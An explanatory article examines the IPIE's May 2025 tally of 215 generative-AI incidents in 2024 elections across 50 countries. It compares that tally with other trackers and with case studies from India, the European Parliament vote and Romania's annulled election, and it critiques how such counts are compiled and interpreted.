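# The IPIE's count of generative AI incidents in the 2024 elections

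## Predictions and early tallies, 2023 to March 2025

In May 2025 the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, published *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide*, which counted 215 reported uses of generative AI in that year's elections across 50 countries. Journalists, a think tank and two university teams had been keeping similar lists since 2023, and they and their readers were already arguing over what such lists can prove.

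Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request; ChatGPT is the best-known example. Of its products, deepfakes worried election officials most. Paris and Donovan, in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, used that word for video altered by machine learning. Its meaning has since widened, and in the election debate it usually refers to AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Paris and Donovan also coined "cheap fake" for misleading media made with ordinary software or none, such as a slowed-down speech, a lookalike, or old footage under a new caption.

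In the election tallies, an incident is one reported use of generative AI in connection with an election, listed once, whether or not it hurt anyone. A speech that a candidate openly has translated by AI can count, and so can a forged recording of a candidate plotting fraud. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses "AI incident" only for events that led to actual harm and calls potential harm a "hazard". Readers who apply that definition to the election tallies will mistake them for lists of harmful events.

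### What people expected of 2024

ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and tools for cloning voices and faces became cheap and easy to use. An unusually large part of the world then voted in 2024, which made the year look like a test of generative AI's effect on elections. International IDEA's *The 2024 Global Elections Super-Cycle* lists 74 national elections in which about 3 billion people could vote. Other bodies' estimates range from two to four billion, partly because some count expected voters and others count everyone eligible.

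Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, gave one of the earliest prominent warnings at a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether language models that can predict how people answer surveys might help organisations work out how to steer voters. Altman replied that this was "one of my areas of greatest concern" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing*, 2023). CNN (2023) reported that he was concerned because an election was coming the next year and the models were improving.

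Fox Business' *Ex-Google CEO says 2024 elections 'will be a mess'* reports that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told CNBC on 26 June 2023 that the 2024 elections were "going to be a mess" because social media companies were not protecting people from false AI-generated material. He added that those companies were shrinking their safety teams. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2024* (2024), published on 10 January 2024, put misinformation and disinformation at the top of the short-term risks facing the world and tied them to AI and the coming elections. The ranking came from a September 2023 survey of more than 1,400 experts, policy-makers and business leaders, so it measured how worried such people were.

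Schmidt was worried about large volumes of fake content. Altman expressed his concern in answer to Hawley's question about persuasion tailored to individual voters, which can rely on true statements and leaves little for journalists to find. The later tallies mainly covered fakes and other visible uses of AI, and could hardly have captured this kind of persuasion.

### The first tallies

The German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, started collecting deepfakes on 1 September 2023. In the last days before Slovakia's election at the end of that month, deepfake recordings circulated of a liberal party leader seeming to discuss rigging the vote and raising the price of beer. The German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images* explains how staff found and counted cases. They followed Google news alerts for countries with national elections, relied mostly on English-language media, and added cases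 from other public lists. They included a deepfake if it had drawn international coverage or a fact-check, and looked for a second source when the story came from a small local outlet. They excluded AI-written text and counted several fakes that pushed the same story at about the same time as one entry.

Under these rules, the German Marshall Fund counted 133 deepfakes in 30 countries, according to its *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings*, and found a significant deepfake campaign in 39% of the elections held since autumn 2023. AI audio featured in 69% of the entries and AI video in 55%, and many entries had both. The United States accounted for 36 entries and the United Kingdom for four. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in deepfake use, but American campaigns also last far longer and the world's press watches them more closely. A list built from press coverage cannot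 separate these explanations.

The technology magazine WIRED ran a broader list, the AI Elections Project, of known uses of AI to make political content during elections worldwide in 2024. When two Princeton computer scientists analysed the list late that year, it had 78 entries, 24 of them from the United States. WIRED included many cases that the German Marshall Fund's rules excluded, such as chatbots that gave wrong answers about voting, speeches that a consulting firm wrote with AI, and a chatbot running for mayor in Wyoming. Rest of World, a publication that covers technology outside the West, opened its own tracker in April 2024 out of concern that elections in poorer countries would get less attention, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

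Political scientists at Purdue University in Indiana built the largest collection, which also differed most from the others. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a database begun in June 2023 with entries going back to 2017. Coders started from English-language news stories about prominent fakes and followed links to further articles and posts. They collected images and video, mainly from the United States. For each item they recorded views, likes and shares where they could, the apparent purpose, and any harm that the press had reported. By early 2025 the database held just under 500 examples. It excluded sound-only fakes, such as phone calls using cloned voices. It included cheap fakes, which don't require AI, so its total is not a count of AI use.

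New York University's AI Political Archive was meant to collect examples of AI use that the news was missing. According to *Launching the AI Political Archive* (2024), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, the project opened in July 2024 with the American Association of Political Consultants' foundation and would focus on state and local races, which few reporters cover. Consultants were to submit examples of their own work, including harmless ones. The archive ended with 71 examples.

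The four totals range from 71 to nearly 500, mostly because of different counting rules. Adding them together would count some incidents more than once, because the lists overlap. Both WIRED's list and New York University's include the most notorious American case, a January 2024 robocall in which a cloned voice of President Biden told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary.

### How much was deceptive, and what AI added

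The two Princeton scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, had argued in earlier essays that AI would not bring a misinformation apocalypse. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they checked every WIRED entry for intent to deceive. They counted fake media that made a candidate appear to say something they hadn't said as deceptive, but not parody, a chatbot's wrong answer to an honest question, or a candidate's open use of AI to improve campaign material.

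They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Campaigning was the most common use among those 39, with 22 cases, of which 19 seemed designed to improve campaign material. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages that an AI clone of his voice read to voters. Venezuelan journalists presented the news through AI avatars so that the government could not punish them. The essay first said that most AI use was not deceptive, but a correction changed this to half, or 39 of 74 excluding four financial scams that used politicians' faces.

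Entries classed as not deceptive could still be harmful. In the full table, Princeton University's *WIRED data*, they include deepfake pornography of the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and a manipulated image in hateful advertisements by Germany's far-right party. Some entries could also have been classed differently. A video that falsely showed the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi being sworn in as prime minister was classed as campaigning, with no intent to deceive. Because the entries were split evenly, reclassifying one or two would give either side a majority. The analysis does show that a large part of what journalists logged as AI in elections was not an attempt to fool voters. That part would probably be larger in a fuller sample, since a malicious fake is more newsworthy than a translated speech.

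Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated what content similar to the 39 deceptive entries would have cost to make without AI. They priced most of the fakes using freelance rates of about $200 an hour for a voice actor and about $50 an hour for a video editor or someone good with Photoshop. For a network of automated accounts that promoted a political party in Ghana, they assumed disinformation writers could be hired at $300 a month. No case came to more than a few hundred dollars. One video in WIRED's list turned out to have used a hired stage actor and no AI.

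An obvious objection is that this is the price of one item, and that somebody who wants the same lie in twenty languages, with a new version every hour, saves much more than an actor's fee. The two authors answer that getting people to see a falsehood has always been harder than making one, and that AI does not make an audience cheaper. They argue that the people who do see falsehoods mostly agree with them already and are not choosy about quality, so a larger supply competes for the same limited attention. This may well be right, but it is an argument about how persuasion works, and the 78 entries do not test it. The authors think it fits best where a race is close and polarised and the main parties can reach voters about equally well.

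They give more figures for their comparison with cheap fakes. The News Literacy Project, an American educational group, catalogued misinformation about the 2024 US election and found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content. An Indian fact-checker reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventional edits as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was above twenty to one. In one Indian example, the editor removed only the word "not" from a clip of Gandhi saying that Narendra Modi would not win. These ratios cover only what fact-checkers picked up and recognised. A good voice clone may be harder to spot than an old clip with a new caption, in which case the true ratios are lower, though fact-checkers would have to have missed many clones to close a gap of twenty to one.

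A percentage from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, seemed to support the same conclusion and was repeated more widely than any of the tallies. In *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, Clegg (2024), writing as the company's president of global affairs, said that the feared risks "did not materialize in a significant way". He reported that during the year's major elections, fact-checkers' ratings of AI material about politics, elections or social questions made up "less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation". The figure covered elections in the US, Bangladesh, Indonesia, India, Pakistan, France, the UK, South Africa, Mexico and Brazil, and the vote for the European Parliament.

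Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024) explained that the ratings are verdicts by Meta's outside fact-checking partners, so the "less than 1%" is a share of the misinformation those partners had checked, not of all posts, political posts or what people saw. Clegg gave no totals, so the figure could mean dozens of items or many thousands, and he did not describe how fact-checkers chose what to look at. Private messages are a particular gap, because the German Marshall Fund found that many of the deepfakes it recorded had first spread through WhatsApp groups. In the same post, Clegg said that Meta's image generator had refused 590,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates and President Biden in the month before election day. Many of those requests were surely jokes, but nobody outside the industry knows how often people got such pictures from other companies' tools.

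### Too little data for a verdict

Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) of New York University agreed on 4 March 2025, in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, that the worst predictions had failed, and said they had warned against the "sky is falling" talk a year earlier. But they considered it just as hasty to say that political misinformation is not an AI problem, which is the subtitle of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay. With so few examples, they thought too little was known to support either position.

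Brennen and colleagues cited the trouble they had with their own archive as evidence. Consultants sent in very little, perhaps because voters dislike the idea of AI in campaigns and nobody wanted to admit using it. Social media companies had in recent years cut off the large-scale data that researchers used to work with, which left the public libraries of political advertisements run by Meta and Google. Both companies require some political advertisers to disclose digitally created content, but the disclosure appears as a small grey line of text on the advertisement and not in the data that researchers can download. Research assistants therefore had to open advertisements one at a time to look for it. Brennen and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no column for AI in the spreadsheet.

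This is a strong objection to any claim about how common AI content was. Kapoor and Narayanan had conceded in a note that a list of 78 might mean either a small problem or a very incomplete list, and were somewhat reassured that the German Marshall Fund's total was of similar size. But two lists compiled largely from press coverage will tend to miss the same things, so their similar size is weak evidence that either is complete. The objection does much less to weaken the point about cost, which would hold for a voice clone whether there were 78 of them or 78,000. Even a complete list could not have shown how the material affected voters. Walker and colleagues had acknowledged this limit in their own database, noting that people take in many messages and counter-messages over time, so a harm can seldom be attributed to a single fake.

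By the spring of 2025, the common view was nonetheless that AI had affected the 2024 elections less than expected, and it was held more firmly than the data justified. TIME's *AI's Underwhelming Impact on the 2024 Elections* stated this view in its title. Aspen Digital, an Aspen Institute programme that had spent the year preparing American election officials for AI, accepted that the worst had not happened at scale but rejected the description of AI as "the dog that didn't bark". It pointed to a Russian-backed campaign that had used software to create fake social media users, some with more than 100,000 followers. It also stated as fact, without citing evidence, that the fake recording in Slovakia had made the candidate lose the election. It predicted that AI's influence would grow, with Canada, Germany and Australia voting in 2025 and the American midterms due in 2026.

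## The IPIE report of May 2025: method and findings

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) models itself on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses research on global warming. It launched in Washington in May 2023 with more than 200 researchers from 55 countries. Myers (2023) reported in *With Climate Panel as a Beacon, Global Group Takes On Misinformation* that Sheldon Himelfarb had outlined the idea two years earlier at an online meeting organised by the Nobel Foundation. In its launch statement, the IPIE (2023) promised neutral assessments of the world's information environment and evaluations of policies to protect it. Philip Howard, who directed a research programme on misinformation at Oxford, co-founded the panel and chaired it at its launch, according to the Oxford Martin School's *International Panel on the Information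 Environment launches at 2023 Nobel Prize Summit* (2023).

Unlike the climate panel it is modelled on, the IPIE is not an intergovernmental body. The IPIE's *Transparency & Accountability* describes it as a charitable foundation in the Canton of Zurich, governed by trustees who serve three-year terms. Its funders include the Omidyar Network and the Conrad N. Hilton Foundation, according to the IPIE's *Announcements*. The climate panel reviews research that others have published, whereas the IPIE collected its own data for its election paper. The findings therefore depend heavily on what its team chose to collect and how they labelled it.

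Inga Trauthig led the analysis as consulting scientist and wrote the paper with Howard and Sebastian Valenzuela, the IPIE's chief science officer. She is a research professor at Florida International University, according to Heights Library's *Inga Trauthig*. An earlier paper, *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Elections* (Trauthig and Woolley, 2024), introduced a series of reports on the technology's role in elections in the United States, Europe, India, Mexico and South Africa.

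### What the IPIE published

The IPIE (2025) announced the results in a press release on 27 May 2025. The main document, a technical paper whose title ends with "Searching for Solutions", was based on a database of incidents. The IPIE condensed the paper in a Summary for Policymakers, *Generative AI in Electoral Campaigns: Mapping Global Patterns*.

The IPIE meant the work to help governments run elections better, strengthen public trust in elections and raise turnout. It recommended no specific measures in the press release, though Trauthig called for support for "efforts that promote the responsible use of AI in democratic contexts". The headline figures are of little help to officials choosing such efforts, because they do not compare countries with different rules.

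The IPIE also described its data as the first open-access database of generative AI election incidents. That claim is hard to accept as worded, because the German Marshall Fund already had a public map of election deepfakes, and Princeton's table of WIRED's 78 cases had been open to anyone since late 2024. Walker and colleagues had presented the Purdue database in the 2024 proceedings of a leading AI conference. Rest of World had promised in an interview with GIJN that others could use its tracker, which would also cover harmless uses, such as the AI-assisted video speech that let Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister, address supporters from prison. *Electoral integrity* collects election cases from the AI Incident Database, a long-running public collection of AI failures of all kinds.

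The IPIE set out to cover every country with a competitive national election and every kind of generative AI, including helpful uses. Most earlier lists were narrower in region or type of content.

### From news reports to 215 entries

The IPIE included all 50 countries that it classed as holding competitive national elections in 2024, but did not define "competitive" in its web summary or press release. Political scientists generally use the word for elections that the opposition is allowed to contest and could win, though they disagree about borderline cases. International IDEA's list of 74 national elections is longer partly because it counts elections, and a country can hold more than one in a year. The choice of countries affects the results. If the IPIE had included ten more countries and found no incidents in them, the share of countries with incidents would have fallen from 80% to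 67%.

The IPIE's count did not cover local elections. IVADO (2025), a Canadian AI research consortium, cited at least 75 uses of AI that one laboratory had found in Brazil's municipal elections of October 2024. That is more than a third as many as the IPIE counted worldwide. IVADO considered local elections especially vulnerable because local authorities often lack the resources to deal with AI.

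The team then searched what the IPIE called "global media", aiming to capture all reported political uses of generative AI in the 50 countries. The IPIE did not list the outlets, search terms or languages in its press release or web summary, and referred readers to its website for the full method. Following the local press in 50 countries would require dozens of languages, while a search mainly in English finds the stories that international news agencies and fact-checkers chose to pass on. A small country may therefore have no entries because its campaign involved no AI, or because nobody wrote about it in a language the team could read.

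An incident could be almost any reported political use of generative AI. The IPIE's examples include deepfakes, precise voter targeting, coordinated campaigns and foreign interference. A robocall to thousands of homes and a meme that few people noticed may therefore each count once. The IPIE published no rule for duplicates in either short document, although the German Marshall Fund had needed one for fakes that pushed the same story. If, for example, one of the IPIE's foreign entries was a network that had made 30 videos, listing each video separately would have raised the total to 244 and the foreign share from 20% to about 30%.

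AI makes this problem worse because it can produce variations with little effort. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), an interview study of the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India, warns about "AIPasta", in which a propagandist has AI reword one message many times so that it seems to come from many people. An incident tally might include such a campaign only once, or miss it if no journalist connected the posts.

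For each entry, the IPIE recorded who used generative AI, how they used it and what role it played in the election. A scientific panel vetted the results, but the IPIE did not say in the press release who sat on the panel, who coded the entries, or whether different coders reached the same answers.

Researchers usually test agreement by having two people label the same entries separately. The percentage on which they agree can be misleadingly high, because some agreement is due to chance. If two coders each labelled 69% of entries harmful at random, they would still agree about 57% of the time. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by the largest possible gain over chance. In this example, coders who agreed on 80% of entries would score about 0.53, which researchers usually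 call moderate. Vetting by a panel can catch mistakes, but it cannot replace this test, because it does not show whether another team would have labelled the same news stories the same way.

### The headline figures

The IPIE published its main results as rounded percentages. The table converts them to counts, some of which could be off by one because of the rounding.

| Finding | Share | Base | Approximate number |
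|---|---:|---|---:|
| Countries with at least one incident | 80% | 50 countries | 40 |
| Incidents involving content creation | 90% | 215 incidents | 194 |
| Incidents with no known source | 46% | 215 incidents | 99 |
| Incidents from candidates and parties | 25% | 215 incidents | 54 |
| Incidents from foreign actors | 20% | 215 incidents | 43 |
| Incidents from other sources | 9% | 215 incidents | 19 |
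| Incidents described as having a harmful role | 69% | 215 incidents | 148 |

The 80% figure is probably the most reliable of these. One genuine case is enough to put a country among the 40, so cases the team missed could only raise the number. Correcting mistaken entries could lower it. WIRED's list, for example, included a supposed deepfake that turned out to show a hired actor. But one case is a low threshold. The German Marshall Fund looked for significant deepfake campaigns and found them in 39% of elections. The Irish Times' *‘Really scary territory’* (2025) reported that AI had been used in 80% of elections globally, which changes the unit from countries to elections and drops the restriction to competitive national votes.

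The mean was 4.3 incidents per country, or about 5.4 in the countries that had any. Neither figure describes a typical country well. If the 215 incidents had been distributed at random, with each incident equally likely to occur in any of the 50 countries, the chance of a given country having none would have been (49/50)^215, or about 1.3%. On average, fewer than one of the 50 countries would have had none. In fact ten had none, so either the use of AI or the reporting of it was heavily concentrated.

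Other tallies suggest that many of the incidents were in the United States, which accounted for 27% of the German Marshall Fund's entries and 31% of WIRED's. *Surge in election-related deepfakes* (Gibson, 2026) described a later count by Surfshark, which sells privacy software, of 235 election deepfake incidents in news reports from 46 countries, with 87 (37%) in the United States. If the US share of the IPIE's list was also between 27% and 37%, then 58 to 80 of the 215 incidents were American, and the other 49 countries averaged about three each.

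Content creation, which covers audio messages, images, videos and social media posts, accounts for 90% of the incidents, leaving about 21 for all other uses combined, including voter targeting. Targeting may have been rare, but it also leaves little for reporters to find, so the 90% figure reflects what outsiders can notice at least as much as what campaigns did with the technology.

The figures for sources also need care, because the largest group, 99 incidents, has no known source. Among the roughly 116 incidents with a known source, candidates and parties made up 47% and foreign actors 37%. The other 99 cannot be assumed to divide the same way, because a candidate who publishes an AI-made advertisement under their own name is easy to identify, while the maker of an anonymous voice clone has good reason to hide. If foreign actors had made all the unknown items, their share of the total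 would be 66%; if candidates and parties had, theirs would be 71%. Neither extreme is likely, but the data alone cannot show whether domestic or foreign use was more common.

### What "harmful role" means

The 69% figure is the easiest to misread. In its web summary, the IPIE wrote that these incidents "were described as having a harmful role in the election". In the press release, it used "cataloged" in the list of findings, while Trauthig said "portrayed". "Portrayed" suggests that the judgement came from the news reports, and "cataloged" that it came from the IPIE's coders. Either way, the label records somebody's assessment of an incident and does not establish that the material deceived a voter, kept anyone from voting or changed anyone's vote.

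The label also covers more than deception, so the 69% does not contradict Kapoor and Narayanan's finding of deceptive intent in half of WIRED's cases. In *The good, the bad, and the obscure*, Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters (2026) sorted cases from two tracking projects by what people used AI to do, including informing, campaigning, dissenting, disinforming, defaming and impersonating. These categories are more informative than a label of harm because an election authority would respond quite differently to an impersonation of a candidate than to an insulting cartoon.

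CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* describes all 215 incidents as deepfake disinformation, although about 67 of them were not labelled harmful. This description treats every translated speech or openly AI-made advertisement in the database as an attempt to deceive.

"It remains difficult to measure the specific impact of GenAI", Trauthig said in the IPIE press release, and she extended the point to any technology and any particular election. In the same statement, however, she said that harmful misuse had largely eclipsed the potential benefits of these tools in 2024. The data do not support that comparison. More of the reported incidents were labelled harmful than not, but a count of labels is no measure of whether one damaging forgery outweighs a hundred useful translations. Valenzuela's description of generative AI as "a present force" is safer if it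 means that people were using the technology in many countries than if it means that the technology was swaying elections, which would need other evidence.

### What news coverage leaves out

Malicious fakes make better news stories than harmless uses of AI, so press coverage may inflate the harmful share by an unknown amount. If the press was four times as likely to report a harmful use as a harmless one, for example, the 67 incidents not labeled harmful would represent 268, and the harmful share would fall from 69% to about 36%. Counting harmful fakes that stay in private chats would raise the share.

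The subject also drew heavy news coverage. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* reports nearly 30,000 news articles in one year on how generative AI might affect elections, at a time when AI-made material was spreading only sporadically. Reporters who look for deepfakes will find more of them, so a rise in a media-based count may partly reflect more people looking.

There is a reasonable argument for counting news stories anyway. DGAP's *AI/Democracy Initiative*, a similar project at the German Council on Foreign Relations, acknowledges that the data are incomplete because campaigns do not disclose their use of AI, but argues that the incidents the media cover are probably the ones that matter most to public debate. This argument is fairly convincing for public scandals, where the coverage itself brings the fake to a wider audience. It is much less convincing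 for personalised messages and private groups, where a campaign could reach many people without any news coverage.

The IPIE's percentages are all shares of countries or incidents, so none of them measures how common AI content was. Even a complete list of incidents would not show this without a total to compare it with. The 215 incidents could be a large or a tiny part of the AI-made political material that people posted in 2024, and that material could be a large or a tiny part of everything they saw about the elections.

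Researchers can get closer to this by starting with posts instead of news stories. Democracy Reporting International found that about 7% of Facebook and Instagram posts from the party accounts of the German far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) contained AI-generated content during the 2025 election. A count based on news stories might have recorded all of those posts as one entry. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) uses detection software on American candidates' posts to estimate how their use of AI changes over time, which kinds of candidates use it and whether state laws affect it. Twenty-six states passed laws on deceptive or harmful AI content in elections between 2019 and 2025, so researchers can compare states with and without such laws.

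Detection software misses some AI content and wrongly flags some human-made content, and a study of candidates' accounts leaves out anonymous uploads, the largest group in the IPIE's data. *Generative Propaganda* recommends building on projects in which volunteers donate their social media data or let researchers record what appears on their screens. These projects can measure exposure to material regardless of who made it, but they are slow to set up in many countries at once.

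## India and the European Union: the count beside local studies

The IPIE's web summary and press release give no figures for individual countries. The figures here come second-hand from the 2025 report by CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups. India and the United States had 30 entries each, more than any other country, and France had 10. Eight countries had 10 or more. Belgium, Finland and Lithuania were among the countries with the fewest entries, some of which had only one.

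The United States accounts for a surprisingly low 14% of the IPIE's incidents, compared with 27% to 37% in the other tallies. Either the IPIE searched harder outside the United States than the others did, or it combined more American cases into single incidents.

The IPIE does not mention the European Parliament election of June 2024 in either short document and probably did not treat it as one of its "competitive national elections". The four EU members that CIVICUS names all held a national vote that year, and including the whole Union would have taken 27 of the 50 places. Some French entries may still concern the European campaign. France voted for the European Parliament on 9 June and for its National Assembly from 30 June, so a fake of President Macron from early June could relate to either campaign.

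### Sixty-two cases in one country

About 642 million Indians voted over six weeks in April, May and June 2024. DGAP's *India*, a study with the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, reviewed 1,536 news articles from 1 January to 30 June and found 62 separate AI-related cases. That is about twice the 30 the IPIE counted in India and equal to 29% of its world total of 215. However, the 62 are not a subset of the 215. If they replaced the IPIE's 30 Indian entries, the world total would rise to 247 and India's share would be 25%.

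DGAP searched the media monitoring service Cision for articles about AI, social media platforms and the main parties and candidates, with search terms adapted to each country's language. Researchers then read the results and entered each incident once, however many articles covered it. Indian partners sorted the cases into threat categories from a framework of the EU's diplomatic service, with an extra category for political uses that fitted none of them.

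Both studies include harmless uses of AI, and both depend on somebody having reported the use. But the IPIE counted only generative AI, while DGAP counted AI of any kind. The trends DGAP describes in India include microtargeting and data-driven campaigning. For example, the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had an app called Saral that collected users' caste, religion, age and voter number. The party combined such data with past election results to grade polling areas from "safe" to "difficult". A study of AI in elections could reasonably include this, but a study of generative AI should leave it out unless the party also used the data to generate messages.

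The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in search effort. DGAP's researchers went through about 25 articles for every Indian case they found. Reading as many articles for each of the IPIE's 50 countries as DGAP read for India would have meant nearly 77,000 articles.

### What Indian campaigns did with AI

*Generative AI and Its Influence on India’s 2024 Elections* (Dhanuraj, Harilal and Solomon, 2024), the Indian paper from the same project, describes some of the cases. Deciding how the IPIE would have classed them requires judgement.

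Two parties in the southern state of Tamil Nadu used AI to recreate dead leaders. In January 2024 an AI-generated Muthuvel Karunanidhi, a former chief minister, addressed his party's youth wing by video, and in February the rival party posted a message in the cloned voice of its late leader, Jayalalithaa. The source in both cases is a party, but the harm label is less obvious. Voters knew that both politicians were dead, so the clips hardly deceived anyone about that, but neither leader could consent to the words. A coder who follows the tone of the press might choose either label.

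Arvind Kejriwal, chief minister of Delhi, was in jail when his party's workers released two messages in a clone of his voice on 23 March, with a notice that AI had made them. The source was again a party, and most coders would call AI's role beneficial. According to CIVICUS, the IPIE classed 38% of the incidents from parties and candidates (about 20 of 54) as beneficial.

Prime Minister Narendra Modi's translated speeches are as easy to classify but much harder to count. Modi used an AI tool to translate a speech into Tamil for a live audience in 2023, before DGAP's search period began. The BJP's app also offered his speeches with voice-overs in eight regional languages. The voice-overs could count as one incident, eight (one per language), or one for every speech.

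Deepfakes of the film stars Ranveer Singh and Aamir Khan criticising Modi and asking people to vote for the opposition Congress party drew more than half a million views. These would almost certainly count as harmful. Their source would count as unknown unless somebody traced the maker, since a video can favour Congress without Congress having made it.

A BJP member in Ajmer, Rajasthan, spent $24,000 on AI-generated personal videos and phone calls intended to reach 1.2 million people, at about two cents each. The messages carried no notice that they were AI-generated. The intended audience was more than twice that of the film-star videos, yet the campaign would add one to the total, the same as a single fake. The campaign is also hard to classify because the candidate's side was campaigning openly, but voters often do not know that the voice in such calls is artificial, as Dhanuraj and colleagues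 note.

Dhanuraj and colleagues assigned a type of threat to every example in their table. They labelled one example "targeting information consumption", although it was an AI news anchor that the Communist Party of India (Marxist) used to wish voters a happy Holi in Bengali. A count of the threats in such a table would look alarming even though it included festival greetings.

The authors also interviewed Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who makes deepfakes commercially. He described about 200 requests during the election, many from politicians who wanted a rival's face put on sexually explicit material. One client wanted a poor-quality fake of their own candidate so that the party could dismiss any genuine damaging video as fake too, but Jadoun refused. Requests like these rarely reach a newspaper, so neither study could have counted them.

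### What Indian fact-checkers found

Shakti, a Google-supported fact-checking project, brought together more than 300 journalists from at least 50 newsrooms during the election. Dhanuraj and colleagues report that only 2% of the content it dealt with was made with AI, and that most misinformation relied on simple edits or on real footage taken out of context. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2024) also found fewer deepfakes than expected, which it attributed to the limits of the tools available in India and the cost of making sophisticated fakes.

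The cost explanation can hold despite the two-cent messages in Ajmer, because a party can automate a short greeting with the voter's name in it, while a convincing video of a rival takes skilled work. Indian parties spent an estimated $50 million on AI-generated content in 2024, about 0.3% of their $16 billion total. So campaigns bought a good deal of AI content, but it made up little of the false material that fact-checkers saw.

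Indians could also send suspicious audio and video to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, a WhatsApp service that opened in March 2024. A World Economic Forum (2024) article reports that the unit had reviewed hundreds of different files and detected AI in them to varying degrees. Because the public chose what to send, these files cannot show how common AI was either, but people clearly found much more content suspicious than the 62 cases in DGAP's news search.

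### Europe in June 2024

For *The Generative AI Factor at the Ballot Box*, Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón (2024) asked researchers in eight member states (France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Poland, Romania, Spain and Sweden) how common generative AI had been in the European Parliament election, who had used it and why. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation, and the Kofi Annan Foundation produced the review together. The researchers observed no significant and widespread use, but Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón caution that nobody can state the exact level when even the platforms struggle to recognise AI content.

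Most of the AI content that researchers did find in the European Union was images from far-right parties. The French group AI Forensics identified 51 AI images on large platforms in May and June, mostly linked to the National Rally and its smaller rival Reconquest. Italy's Lega made 19 AI posts, including one that showed a pregnant Jesus representing Europe beside a traditional family representing Italy. In Germany, regional branches of the AfD published posts in which invented young people explained why they had joined the party. The parties had signed a code in April promising to label AI content, but they almost never did.

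Deceptive fakes also circulated. TikTok accounts used face-swapping to invent three young relatives of the National Rally's Marine Le Pen, and some of their videos passed 600,000 views. The anonymous maker called it a social experiment. Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, shared a fake France 24 report that used a clone of a presenter's voice to describe an alleged Ukrainian plot to kill Macron.

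The European Commission's *Known information interference operations during the June 2024 elections* (2024) reports 131 unlabelled AI items from political parties, combining the work of three research groups. Lega's images alone reached an estimated 3 million Meta users as advertisements. When the Commission surveyed parties, most stated or implied that they had not used AI in their campaign material, and only one, from the Netherlands, confirmed that it had, so asking campaigns is evidently a poor way to measure AI use. The Commission also reports that AI items made up about 4% of fact-checked disinformation in the weeks before the vote, compared with 5% in the preceding months. That is higher than Shakti's 2% or Meta's "less than 1%", but each figure depends on which items the fact-checkers picked.

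Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted far fewer cases. They identified 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election of July 2024, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, as Carter reported for the technology news site Digit. Much of the difference arises because the institute counted only viral cases. An AI picture on a party's regional Facebook page could be one of the Commission's 131 items but not have spread widely enough to be among the institute's 11.

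In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, submitted to a British parliamentary committee in January 2025, Stockwell reported no conclusive evidence that AI falsehoods had meaningfully affected any 2024 election result. His two reasons were that there was little such material compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers, and that the people who consumed it mostly agreed with it already. These reasons make a large effect less likely but don't measure the effect. Stockwell also described harms unrelated to election results. Deepfake pornography distressed the female politicians it depicted, and a Reform UK candidate received abuse after people wrongly concluded from his edited-looking profile picture that he did not exist.

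### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. Intelligence documents that the president declassified in early December described coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers promoting him. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. It objected to the opaque use of digital technologies and AI in the campaign, in breach of electoral law, and to undeclared funding. It did not estimate how many votes any of this had changed, or separate AI's role from the rest.

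In July 2025, two New York Times reporters, Stuart Thompson and Steven Lee Myers, went further and called Romania's election the first major one in which AI had played "a decisive role in the outcome". Their article also ran in the Oman Observer as *AI is starting to wear down democracy* (2025). They cited Romanian officials for the claim that a Russian operation had used AI, but the word "decisive" was their own.

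If they meant that allegations about AI helped to get the vote annulled, the court's reasons support the modest claim that AI was one of several grounds. If they meant that Georgescu would not have come first without AI, the evidence falls well short. It would have to show who saw AI-made material, how much they saw, and how they would otherwise have voted. Mădălina Boțan, the Romanian professor whom the reporters quote, was struck by how quickly content had gone viral. Her remark is about distribution, and coordinated accounts, paid influencers and TikTok's recommendation system can also spread a genuine video. The recommendation system is AI in the broad sense, but not the generative AI that the IPIE set out to count.

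The low European counts don't prove the opposite. Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón, who had a researcher in Romania in June, describe no Romanian case, but the presidential vote was five months later. Stockwell supports his conclusion about 2024 with Turing Institute research published in September and November, before the vote was annulled.

### Definitions, search effort and language

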